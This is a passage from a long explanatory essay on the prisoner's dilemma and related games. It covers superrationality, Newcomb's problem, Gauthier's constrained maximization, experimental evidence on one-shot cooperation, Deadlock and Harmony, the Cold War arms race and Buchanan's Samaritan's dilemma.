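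Defecting is better for each player whether T is 5 or 7, so the condition doesn't affect dominance. It does affect what the players would choose if they could make binding agreements, and it makes "both cooperate" the natural outcome.

A second condition, 2P < T + S, mirrors the first. When both hold, each player gains more from the other's cooperation than she loses by cooperating herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a trade. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one. Each would prefer the other's cap, and each can either keep their own or give it away. Suppose each values their own cap at 1, the other's at 3, and both together at 4. Then T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Keeping one's own cap is worth 1 whatever the other player does, so greed and fear are equally strong, and receiving the other cap is worth 3. Any exchange between two people who have no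 way to enforce it has this form.

### The symmetry argument

Two defectors get 1 each and two cooperators get 3 each, and some philosophers think that rational players ought to be able to reach the better result. According to Howard (1988), Rapoport made the following argument in 1966. Row knows that Column is rational, that Column knows the same about her, and that they are in the same situation. Column will therefore make the same choice as Row, just as two good students will get the same answer to the same sum. Row is then choosing between 3 and 1, so she should cooperate. The philosopher Lawrence Davis defended a version of this argument in 1977. The economist Ken Binmore, in a review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, calls it the "Symmetry Fallacy".

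The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985) gave the argument its most popular form. In 1983 he wrote to twenty friends and asked each to choose C or D once. That choice would apply in a game against each of the other nineteen, with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57, and if everyone defected, $19. Hofstadter reasoned that every rational thinker must accept a valid argument, so they will all choose C or all choose D. Each prefers $57 to $19, so each should choose C. He calls people **superrational** if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

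Hofstadter denies that this requires any strange kind of causation. A schoolgirl who divides 507 by 13 and first gets 49 will expect other children to have written 49. When she finds her mistake and changes her answer to 39, she expects them to have written 39, but she doesn't think their papers have changed. In the same way, he thinks a player should cooperate even if the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk, because working out what is rational also tells her what they have written.

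He also considered whether superrational players might do better by randomizing, and found that cooperating with certainty was best at these payoffs. If T is 7, however, the best probability of cooperating is 5/6. The symmetry argument therefore supports full cooperation only if 2R is at least T + S.

Fourteen of the twenty friends defected. One of them, Scott Buresh, had noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed the others were like him, so he expected six or seven cooperators and calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much as cooperating. Hofstadter objected that Buresh treated the others as like himself when he predicted their choices, but not when he made his own.

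The argument doesn't establish which choice is rational. Even if two ideal reasoners must reach the same answer, both will defect if defecting is the right answer. Hofstadter gets from "we will choose alike" to "we will cooperate" by comparing what everyone gets if all cooperate with what everyone gets if all defect. But Row can't choose between those two outcomes, because she controls only her own move. Van Basshuysen reports a similar objection by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez: if only matching choices are possible, the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because two of its four outcomes are ruled out.

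### Newcomb's problem and the similarity threshold

The argument doesn't require the players to be identical. The philosopher David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected it to a puzzle about prediction. In Newcomb's problem, you can take $1,000 from a transparent box or leave it there. You also get whatever is in an opaque box, which holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. The predictor has already acted, so taking the $1,000 makes you $1,000 richer than if you left it, whatever the opaque box contains. But people who take it usually find the opaque box empty.

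Lewis replaced the predictor with a second person. You and I are each offered $1,000, and each of us gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. This is a prisoner's dilemma with T = $1,001,000, R = $1,000,000, P = $1,000 and S = 0. Lewis argued that it is also a Newcomb problem for each of us, because a prediction needn't be made in advance or by anyone who thinks of it as a prediction. One way to predict what I will do is to put a replica of me in a replica of my situation and watch, and another person in the same position is also a replica of me, though usually a poor one.

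How good does the replica have to be? Let *q* be the probability that the other player chooses as you do, whichever choice you make. On average, cooperating then gives *q*R + (1 − *q*)S, and defecting gives *q*P + (1 − *q*)T. Cooperating gives more if *q*(R − P) > (1 − *q*)(T − S), that is, if

*q* > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this **similarity threshold** is 5/7, or about 71%. With Lewis's payoffs it is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005, barely above chance, which matches the figure he gives. The threshold is always below 1, and it is always above one half because T − S is larger than R − P in a prisoner's dilemma. It also rises with T. Raising T from 5 to 10 in the first example gives a threshold of 10/12, or about 83%.

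Using a single number *q* assumes that cooperators and defectors are equally good at predicting their opponents. Let *a* be the probability that the other player cooperates if you do, and *b* the probability that the other player defects if you do. In the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating gives you more on average if 3*a* + 4*b* > 5. This holds if *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.85, but not if *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.6.

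Each of Hofstadter's friends played 19 games. Each cooperator faced 5 other cooperators and each defector faced 13 other defectors, so 3*a* + 4*b* was about 3.5. Each cooperator earned $15 and each defector $43. The friends were bright and had read the same letter, but their choices gave no support for treating them as replicas of one another.

Psychologists have turned the idea into a theory of how people choose. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* combines its revision of Rapoport and Guyer's taxonomy with a classification based on "subjective expected relative similarity", which sorts games by whether a player's choice can depend on how similar she thinks the other player is to her. The theory can correctly describe what people do even if their reasoning is mistaken.

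### The reply that the choices are independent

Lewis would take the thousand. He accepts that those who decline it will probably get their millions, but whether he gets his million doesn't depend on what he does now. Taking the thousand leaves him $1,000 better off whatever the other player does, and he holds to this no matter how certain he is that they will both make the same choice.

The disagreement is about which probabilities belong in the calculation. Evidential decision theory uses the probability that the other cooperates given that I do, so my choice counts as evidence about the other's. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the other would cooperate if I did. If my choice has no effect on the other's, that probability is the same whether I cooperate or defect. The advantage of defecting is then 1 + *x*, as before, and the similarity threshold doesn't matter.

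Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, makes the point without decision theory. When he misbehaved as a child, his mother used to ask what would happen if everybody behaved like that. He agrees that it would be bad, "but I am not everybody; I am just me." He finds his mother's mistake in Spinoza and in Kant's categorical imperative too, and considers the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma trivial. He allows that what everybody else is doing is sometimes a very good reason to do the same, as when people choose which side of the pavement to step to and both gain by matching.

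John Leslie (1991) takes the opposite view. He imagines a universe with two halves and a perfect double of himself in the other half. If he wants a bird killed there, he only needs to throw a stone at one here, because his double is bound to throw one too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it works just as well as causing for getting things done. His example is persuasive because he stipulates that the double can't do otherwise, which isn't true of an ordinary opponent.

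In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bonanno separates two questions that disputants often confuse, whether a choice is rational given a player's beliefs and whether those beliefs are reasonable. If a choice is rational when it is best given the player's preferences and beliefs, then cooperating is rational for a player who believes the other will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. Critics answer that a table of simultaneous choices already includes the assumption that neither choice influences the other. Even if both players are sure to make the same choice, they say, Row has to consider what she would get if she alone changed hers.

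In Bonanno's example, the rational choice depends on what Row believes rather than on the facts. Suppose that Column is a computer programmed to copy Row's choice. Row would do best to cooperate. But if she doesn't know about the program and believes that Column will defect whatever she does, it is rational for her to defect.

When two people choose separately and know that they do, the reply succeeds on causal decision theory, and even evidential decision theory supports cooperating only if the players are similar enough. With Lewis's payoffs, very little similarity is needed. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, much more is needed, and a player must have evidence that the other is likely to choose as she does. Knowing that both are rational isn't enough, since rational players could both defect. Bermúdez extends his objection to Lewis's argument, but it has less force there because all four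 outcomes can still happen at a reliability of 0.6.

### Gauthier's constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked which disposition gives a player the highest payoff, rather than which move does. A straightforward maximizer always chooses the move with the highest payoff for her. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If people can recognize one another's dispositions, constrained maximizers get 3 when they meet each other, while straightforward maximizers get 1 against everyone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer and to act like one.

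He allowed for people misjudging each other. Suppose a fraction *c* of the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them recognize each other and cooperate with probability *a*, and a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one with probability *b*. In every other case both players defect. On average a constrained maximizer gets 1 + 2*ca* − (1 − *c*)*b*, and a straightforward maximizer gets 1 + 4*cb*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than straightforward ones only if *a* is more than 2.5 times *b*. If one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, *a* has to be more than 6.5 times *b*.

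Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects the premise that people can reliably signal their strategic dispositions. He calls it the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. That is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that *b* is zero, but Gauthier needs only a favorable ratio, and stories about successful frauds don't show how often people recognize honest partners. We need experiments to measure how well people can judge each other's dispositions.

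Gauthier's argument faces another objection even if players recognize each other's dispositions perfectly. If Column has recognized Row as a constrained maximizer and is about to cooperate, Row would still get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Gauthier answers that an action is rational if it expresses a disposition that it is rational to have, but his critics don't accept that it is always rational to do what it is rational to be disposed to do. Choosing a disposition is also a different game from choosing a move, because the other player responds to the disposition. The same is true of the philosopher Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation", which means cooperating only with someone who would cooperate if you did and defect if you didn't. The prisoner's dilemma as usually defined doesn't allow such conditional strategies, because each player moves without knowing the other's choice.

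Gauthier later made Pareto efficiency, rather than equilibrium, the test of a rational solution. As van Basshuysen describes the theory, players should choose a Pareto-efficient equilibrium if there is one, and otherwise an outcome better for both than any equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual cooperation.

Van Basshuysen tests Gauthier's theory on a game of Chicken in which both players get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, the swerver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In each of the two pure equilibria, one player swerves and the other doesn't. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each swerves nine times in ten and expects −1/10. Both players do worse in the mixed equilibrium than if they both swerved, so Gauthier must choose one of the pure ones. But these differ only in which player comes out ahead, and the players are in identical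 positions, so there is no rational ground for preferring either. His theory also doesn't select the outcome in which both swerve, which looks like the cooperative one.

Van Basshuysen concludes that the theory is inconsistent, but allows that another theory might justify cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without contradiction. A defender could remove the contradiction by limiting Gauthier's rule to games with a single equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome. But the rule would then apply to little besides the prisoner's dilemma and the one-sided dilemmas, and it would need a justification beyond giving the result its supporters want.

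## How people play the prisoner's dilemma once

Many people cooperate with a stranger even when they play the prisoner's dilemma only once. Most experiments, starting with the first one in 1950, have had the same two people play repeatedly, which gives a selfish player a reason to build a good reputation. *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016) reports an experiment that removed this reason. In 12 classroom sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, 348 people each chose once between "A" and "B". The experimenters then paired them anonymously at random and paid them in dollars.

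In every session T was $7, P was $2 and S was $1, while R varied from $3 to $6. After choosing, the players guessed what share of the room had cooperated, and earned $3 if they were within five percentage points.

| R | Cooperated | Cooperators' average guess | Defectors' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 23% | 47% | 28% |
| $4 | 34% | 59% | 35% |
| $5 | 51% | 65% | 30% |
| $6 | 60% | 68% | 43% |

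Players who cared only about their own money would have defected in all four games. At the cooperation rates in the table, a defector earned on average $1.70 more than a cooperator when R was $3, and $1 more when R was $6. These are small sums, but average earnings were only about $11, including $4 for turning up.

### Which payoffs matter

Raising R increases the advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and it also reduces what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator. Either change could explain the result. To separate them, researchers use indices built from the three gaps between the payoffs. Rapoport proposed the best-known index in 1967, dividing R − P by the range T − S. Dividing T − R by the same range gives a measure of greed, and dividing P − S by it gives a measure of fear. Mengel instead divides each gap by the larger of its two payoffs. The table gives all six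 indices for the game with R = $5, with and without the $4 for turning up added to every payoff.

| Index | Formula | Payoffs 7, 5, 2, 1 | With $4 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapoport's index | (R − P) / (T − S) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Greed | (T − R) / (T − S) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fear | (P − S) / (T − S) | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Efficiency | (R − P) / R | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Temptation | (T − R) / T | 0.29 | 0.18 |
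| Risk | (P − S) / P | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Rapoport's index, greed and fear always add up to 1, so greed can replace fear without changing the index. Mengel's three measures can vary separately, but they change when the same amount is added to every payoff. For example, if S is 0, risk is 1 however large P is.

Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018) compared 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Her risk index best explained differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained them in games with a fixed number of repetitions. Mengel concluded that policy makers would do better to reduce the risk of cooperating than the temptation to defect. They could do this through information campaigns or direct transfers, for example.

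In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) disagree with Mengel. They reanalyzed her 73 games in which people either played once or changed opponents every round. Some of these games had tied payoffs, and two were really Chicken. Across all 73, cooperation was about 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in risk. Across the 36 that satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S, it was only 0.5 points lower for the same increase, indistinguishable from zero. But with so few games, the margin of error is wide enough to include Mengel's figure, so the reanalysis weakens her result without refuting it.

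Their own experiments are better evidence. R was 500 points in all eight games, and the other payoffs varied so that each of Mengel's indices took a high and a low value. About 160 students and 160 online workers signed up to play all eight games without seeing any results between games. Another 1,609 online workers played one game each.

| T | P | S | Students, all eight games | Online workers, all eight games | Online workers, one game |
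|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600 | 200 | 20 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Lowering S, which only makes cooperating riskier, made no significant difference to cooperation in any of the 12 comparisons. Raising T from 600 to 800 reduced cooperation by about 9 percentage points among students and 11 among online workers who played all eight games, but had no effect on those who played only one. Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice the temptation when they can compare it across games. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), an earlier version, had concluded that temptation mattered most.

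Raising P from 200 to 400, with S also doubled to keep the risk index constant, reduced cooperation by 5 to 10 percentage points in all three groups. The gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, is therefore the best guide to how people play once. Rapoport's index, which has R − P as its numerator, also predicts cooperation, but the size of the effect varies. An increase of 0.1 in the index went with about 3 more percentage points of cooperation in these games and about 7 in Charness's.

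### "Golden Balls" and six decades of experiments

A few dollars may not be enough to make people think hard about defecting. Martijn van den Assem, Dennie van Dolder and Richard Thaler (2012) studied the British television show "Golden Balls", where the stakes averaged more than $20,000. At the end of each episode two contestants talked, and then each secretly chose "split" or "steal". If both split, they shared the jackpot. If only one stole, that contestant took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything. With a £10,000 jackpot, T is £10,000, R is £5,000, and P and S are both zero, so the game is a weak prisoner's dilemma with greed (T > R) but no fear (P = S).

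Of 574 game show contestants, 53% chose to split the jackpot. Rapoport's index is 0.5 for any size of jackpot, and 51% cooperated in Charness's game with the same index. The similar rates may be a coincidence, since the contestants had spent the show together, could make promises and were on television. Cooperation was highest when the jackpot was small by the show's standards, even if most people would take the sum seriously at home. Contestants were less likely to split with someone who had earlier voted to remove them from the show, but no more likely to split with someone they had reason to expect would split.

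People have also become more cooperative over time in laboratory experiments, at least in the United States and China. Mingliang Yuan, Giuliana Spadaro and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American experiments from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. They found a slight rise in cooperation, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *People have become more cooperative in the last 60 years* (2022). They had expected a decline, according to Salon's *Surprisingly, studies find that Americans are actually becoming more cooperative* (2022). Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China*, found a larger rise over a shorter time in 254 Chinese studies from 1999 to 2019.

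These results concern social dilemmas in general. The American data include public goods games, where players decide how much money to put into a common fund. *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* measures cooperation in games where players choose how much to contribute as the percentage of their money they contributed. Spadaro suggests that people in individualistic societies deal with strangers more often and learn to trust them, but we can't tell from a trend over time whether this is the cause.

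### When the other player's move is known

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tested whether people reason by dominance. Their subjects played a series of prisoner's dilemmas, each against a new opponent, and sometimes learned the opponent's choice before making their own. The cooperation rate was 3% when they knew the opponent had defected, 16% when they knew the opponent had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know the opponent's choice.

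This seems to violate the **sure-thing principle**, which says that if you would do something whether or not an event has happened, you should also do it when you don't know whether it has. Shafir and Tversky's explanation is that people who face uncertainty often don't think through each possibility.

Percentages like these don't always show a violation, as Gelastopoulos and Le Mens (2024) point out in *The disjunction effect does not violate the Law of Total Probability*. Some people may cooperate only with cooperators and others only with defectors, and anyone in either group can cooperate when the other's move is unknown without breaking the principle. Cooperation under uncertainty therefore proves a violation only if its rate exceeds the sum of the cooperation rates for the two known moves. In Shafir and Tversky's data it does, since 37% is more than 3% + 16% = 19%. At least 18% of the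 choices under uncertainty were cooperation by people who would have defected against either known move.

*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) found the same order in a retest with 72 Chinese students, who cooperated 20% of the time with known defectors, 30% with known cooperators and 36% when they didn't know the opponent's choice. These averages are compatible with everyone obeying the sure-thing principle, because 36% is less than the sum of the other two rates, 50%. The students also played 150 rounds against opponents they didn't know were fictitious. The researchers excluded 19 other students for answering too fast or too consistently, which may have removed people who reasoned by dominance and defected every time.

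They also used response times to separate a player's initial leaning from how strongly further thought pushed her towards defecting. Learning that the opponent had defected weakened the initial leaning towards cooperation. Not knowing the opponent's move weakened the push towards defecting. The second finding fits Shafir and Tversky's explanation.

In a **sequential** prisoner's dilemma, one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. The second player has nothing to predict, so if she cooperates, it can't be because she failed to think through both of the first player's possible moves. But even a selfish first player has a reason to cooperate if she thinks the second player will cooperate in return.

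The economists Andrea Gallice and Santiago Monzón extended this reason to a line of players who don't know their positions in it. Each player sees only what the last few players did and cooperates if they all cooperated, hoping that those behind her will do the same. If R is 1 and P is 0, this behavior can be an equilibrium for five selfish players who each see two predecessors, as long as T − R is at most 1/3.

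*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta, 2025) reports an experiment in which groups of five played such a game. About 30% of players behaved as the theory predicts and about 10% were altruists, but most were free riders, who chose the dominant strategy of defecting. In a similar earlier experiment with a public goods game, most players cooperated if others did, and few were free riders. People's willingness to reciprocate therefore depends on the game.

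### Why people cooperate

The simplest explanation is that players care about each other, so that the table of dollars isn't the game they are playing. By cooperating rather than defecting, a player who values the other's dollars at *w* of her own gains

- *w*(R − S) − (T − R) against a cooperator
- *w*(T − P) − (P − S) against a defector

Suppose a player values the other player's dollar at *w* of their own. In all four of Charness's games, that player prefers to cooperate against a defector if *w* is above 1/5. Against a cooperator, *w* has to be above 2 when R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, is $3, 1 when R is $4, 1/2 when R is $5, and 1/5 when R is $6. Few people value a stranger's dollar twice as much as their own, but many may value it a quarter as much, so altruism correctly predicts that cooperation rises with R.

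Simple altruism does less well at explaining how cooperation varies with beliefs. An altruist's gain from cooperating with a cooperator, minus the gain from cooperating with a defector, is (1 + *w*)((P − S) − (T − R)). In Charness's games P − S is $1 and T − R is at least $1, so an altruist never has more reason to cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector. Yet of the 24 players who guessed that fewer than 10% of the room had cooperated, only one cooperated, while all 12 who guessed at least 90% did. Either people want to repay kindness with kindness, which this model leaves out, or their own choices influenced their guesses.

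If fear is greater than greed, altruists have more reason to cooperate with cooperators than with defectors. Take T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. For any *w* between 1/4 and 2/3, a player does best to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so two such players are in effect playing a stag hunt. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows that even when players don't know how altruistic the other is, everyone cooperating and everyone defecting can both be equilibria, with the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how common altruism is. In this theory, which Hashidate has not tested on data, players who doubt their beliefs enough will defect even if those beliefs support cooperating.

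Altruism also can't explain the 18% of choices in Shafir and Tversky's experiment that violate the sure-thing principle. An altruist who cooperates when she doesn't know the other player's move would also cooperate in at least one of the two cases where she knows it.

Players might make those choices because they believe others are similar to them and treat their own decision as a sign of what the other player will do. In Charness's data, cooperators' guesses of the other player's chance of cooperating were about 26 points higher than defectors', after allowing for R. On their own guesses, cooperators in the $6 game could expect to earn $4.39 and defectors $4.14, so cooperating would have looked slightly better to someone who reasoned as evidential decision theory recommends. But cooperators actually averaged $4.02 and defectors $5.02, since both had the same chance of meeting a cooperator.

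Players' expectations depend on the payoffs as well as on their own choices. Charness and colleagues asked 199 people who had not played to guess the cooperation rates, and their average guess rose from 46% to 63% as R rose from $3 to $6.

Some people probably cooperate because they are confused. In Gächter's one-game experiment, people had to answer eight questions about the payoff table correctly before they could choose, yet most expected the other player to choose whichever option was labelled "A", regardless of the payoffs. On each index, between 30% and 43% of those who played all eight games made at least one inconsistent choice, such as cooperating when temptation was high and defecting when it was low.

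However, confusion is unlikely to explain most of the cooperation. Random choices wouldn't rise from 23% to 60% when only R changes. Among Charness's players who made the same guess about how many others in the room would cooperate, those with higher scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, were more likely to cooperate, by about 3 percentage points for every 100 points on the test. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* reports that extreme time pressure while people were still reading the instructions reduced cooperation in a one-shot game. If people cooperated because they hadn't understood the game, the time pressure should have increased cooperation. In *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017) found that among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others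 and to say that they trusted strangers.

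## Other games with dominant strategies: Deadlock, Harmony and the one-sided dilemmas

Only seven of the 108 strict games in which at least one player has a dominant strategy have a Pareto-inferior equilibrium. In Deadlock and Harmony both players have a dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but no other outcome is better for both players than the equilibrium.

### Deadlock and Harmony

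| Game | Both cooperate | Only Column defects | Only Row defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|

| Deadlock | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Harmony | 4, 4 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Defecting dominates in Deadlock (T > P > R > S), and both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Cooperating dominates in Harmony (R > S > T > P), where each player prefers cooperating alone to defecting alone.

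Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, illustrates Harmony and Deadlock with trade policy, where cooperating means opening one's market and defecting means protecting it. A pure economic liberal thinks openness is best whatever other countries do, and prefers opening alone to protecting alone. Two governments that think this way are in Harmony and need no trade treaty. A believer in autarky prefers mutual protection to mutual openness, and two such governments are in Deadlock, where no treaty could please both. Negotiation matters for governments between these extremes, such as two in a prisoner's dilemma. Each wants access to the other's market but would like to protect its own.

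Oye sorts games with two comparisons. Players have something to gain from cooperating only if R > P, and they have to coordinate to get it only if T > S. These comparisons don't always show whether a player has a dominant strategy. A player who ranks the outcomes R > P > S > T passes Oye's test for Harmony, since S > T, but she should still defect if she expects the other player to. Cooperating can also be dominant when T > S, so that nobody has to coordinate. Heckathorn (1996) describes how a prisoner's dilemma over a shared good changes as the good becomes more valuable or contributing to it requires a smaller sacrifice. Eventually a defector loses more from the damage to the good than she saves by not contributing, and the ranking becomes R > T > S > P, which is Concord. Heckathorn calls it the "privileged game", after the economist Mancur Olson's term for a group whose members will provide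 a good without being pushed.

### Subtracting a constant

The prisoner's dilemma can become Deadlock or Harmony without any change in the players' reasons for choosing as they do. For example, with payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an outsider could charge each player a fee whenever the other player cooperates. The fee lowers T and R, the payoffs a player can get when the other cooperates, and leaves P and S unchanged.

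| Fee | T | R | P | S | Ranking | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | T > R > P > S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | T > P > R > S | Deadlock |
| 3.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | T > P > S > R | Compromise |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 0 | P > T > S > R | Harmony, with the labels exchanged |
| 5.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | 1 | 0 | P > S > T > R | Concord, with the labels exchanged |

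Row can't avoid the fee, because it depends only on what Column does. In every line of the table, defecting earns her 2 more than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector, so the best responses and the equilibrium stay the same. Marris and colleagues use the general rule that adding a constant to a player's payoffs for any one choice by the other player changes no equilibrium, including mixed ones. A classification based only on best responses therefore puts all five games in one class.

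The fee does change how each player's choice affects the other. Without a fee, Row's cooperation raises Column's payoff by 3 if Column cooperates (R − S) and by 4 if Column defects (T − P). It lowers Row's own payoff by only 2 or 1, so both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With a fee of 2.5, Row's cooperation raises Column's payoff by just 0.5 or 1.5. Each player then gets 0.5 less from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and the dilemma is gone. With a fee of 4.5, Row's "cooperation" lowers Column's payoff by 1.5 or 0.5. The labels are now the wrong way round, since "defect" is better for both the player who chooses it and the other player.

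Greed and fear explain why players defect, but they are equally strong in all five games, so they can't be what makes the prisoner's dilemma a dilemma. Whether mutual defection is worse for the players than mutual cooperation depends on how much each player's cooperation would have been worth to the other, which a player can't learn by looking only at her own gain from switching. The turning point in this example is a fee of 2, which is R − P. People in Gächter's experiments cooperated less when R − P was smaller, so they seem to have taken it into account.

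### Was the nuclear arms race a prisoner's dilemma?

In the 1980s political scientists argued over which of these games the United States and the Soviet Union were playing. The usual answer was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each superpower was better off arming whatever the other did, but both would have preferred mutual disarmament to an arms race. According to Fearon, theorists commonly used a repeated version of the game, in which an arms control agreement is a cooperative equilibrium.

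In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983), the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Scholars had used them to show that conflict can come from the lack of a world government rather than from aggressive intentions. Oye took up Wagner's warning by adapting the advice given to medical students to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. An analyst who sees conflict should "think Deadlock" before asking why two countries failed to achieve a common interest, because they may not have one. For example, if both superpowers preferred an arms race to arms control, the arms race was not puzzling.

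Both sides arm in a prisoner's dilemma and in Deadlock, so behavior alone can't show which game two governments were playing. That requires evidence about whether each government preferred mutual disarmament to mutual arming, and governments have reasons to hide their preferences.

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found archival evidence of a real case of Deadlock. By May 1955 the two superpowers were close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Declassified American documents suggest that the United States did not want an agreement, so Evangelista concludes that the game was Deadlock. One unwilling side is enough to make it so, because no deal can then be better for both. Officials refused in 1982 to declassify much of a June 1955 memorandum from the secretary of defense to the president, and Evangelista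 obtained the full text only in 1989. He also stresses that "the United States" was a coalition of people who disagreed, so any single ranking of outcomes is a simplification.

Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, model arms races as several different games. They rank the outcomes separately for each country and then combine the rankings, so one rival can have the preferences of a prisoner's dilemma while the other has different ones. They leave out Chicken, which they consider too unstable to describe two countries that go on arming for years. They also allow for bad intelligence, bluffing and misread signals, and note that some pairs of preferences lead to an arms race only when information is poor.

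The psychologist Scott Plous thought that this had happened between the superpowers. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, used a survey of the US Senate, answers from people standing in for the Soviet elite, and public statements by both governments. He concluded that the arms race was a "perceptual dilemma", in which the two sides see different payoff tables and neither table is correct. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, gives three conditions for it:

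- Each side prefers mutual arms reductions to every other outcome.
- Each side wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms.
- Each side thinks that what the other would like most is to be the only one armed.

The first two conditions make R the best payoff and S the worst, as in the stag hunt. Each side would disarm if it trusted the other to do so. But each believes the other has prisoner's dilemma preferences and will arm regardless, so it arms too, and the other sees this as proof of its own suspicions.

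The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. In an experiment by Plous (1987, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*), people played either a prisoner's dilemma or a perceptual dilemma against a strategy that matched their moves or one that cooperated unconditionally for a period before it started matching. Players facing the purely matching strategy stayed competitive in both games. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma, as expected, since only a player in the prisoner's dilemma gains by exploiting a cooperator. In Deadlock, opening with cooperation would only give the other side its favorite outcome.

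Plous's evidence about real governments is weaker than his experiment. A senator has good reason to tell a researcher that she would prefer both sides to disarm, whether or not she does, and Evangelista's documents show a government negotiating over disarmament in public while opposing it in private. But those documents concern 1955, and Plous was writing about the 1980s. He accepts that the superpowers' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War. The arms race may have been all three games at different times, and the fact that both sides kept arming does not establish that it was a prisoner's dilemma.

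### The Samaritan's dilemma

When only one player has a dominant strategy, the other has to work out what that player will do. In 1975 the economist James Buchanan, in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, described a game of this kind between someone who can give help and someone who can receive it. Sescon, in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, reproduces Buchanan's table, in which the payoffs are ranks:

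| | Beneficiary works more | Beneficiary works less |
|---|---|---|
| **Giver helps** | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| **Giver doesn't help** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Helping is dominant for the Giver, who gets 4 instead of 2 if the Beneficiary works more and 3 instead of 1 if the Beneficiary works less. The Beneficiary prefers to work less if the Giver helps and more if not. The Giver therefore helps and the Beneficiary works less, which gives the Giver 3 and the Beneficiary 4. Sescon shows that the result is the same whichever player moves first.

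Buchanan saw the same pattern in many places. One of his examples, according to the free-market think tank FEE, was a teacher who raises a complaining student's grade because it is the easy thing to do and then faces more complaints. According to the online magazine ProMarket, he also applied the pattern to property rights, where an owner who finds it burdensome to punish a trespasser is in the Samaritan's position and the trespasser is in the Beneficiary's.

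The Giver would do better if she could commit to helping only a Beneficiary who works more. The Beneficiary would then work more, getting 3 instead of 1. But if the Beneficiary didn't, the Giver would get 1 by refusing and 3 by helping, so her threat to refuse is not credible. Buchanan therefore suggested publishing the rule in advance and delegating the decision to an agent with orders to follow it.

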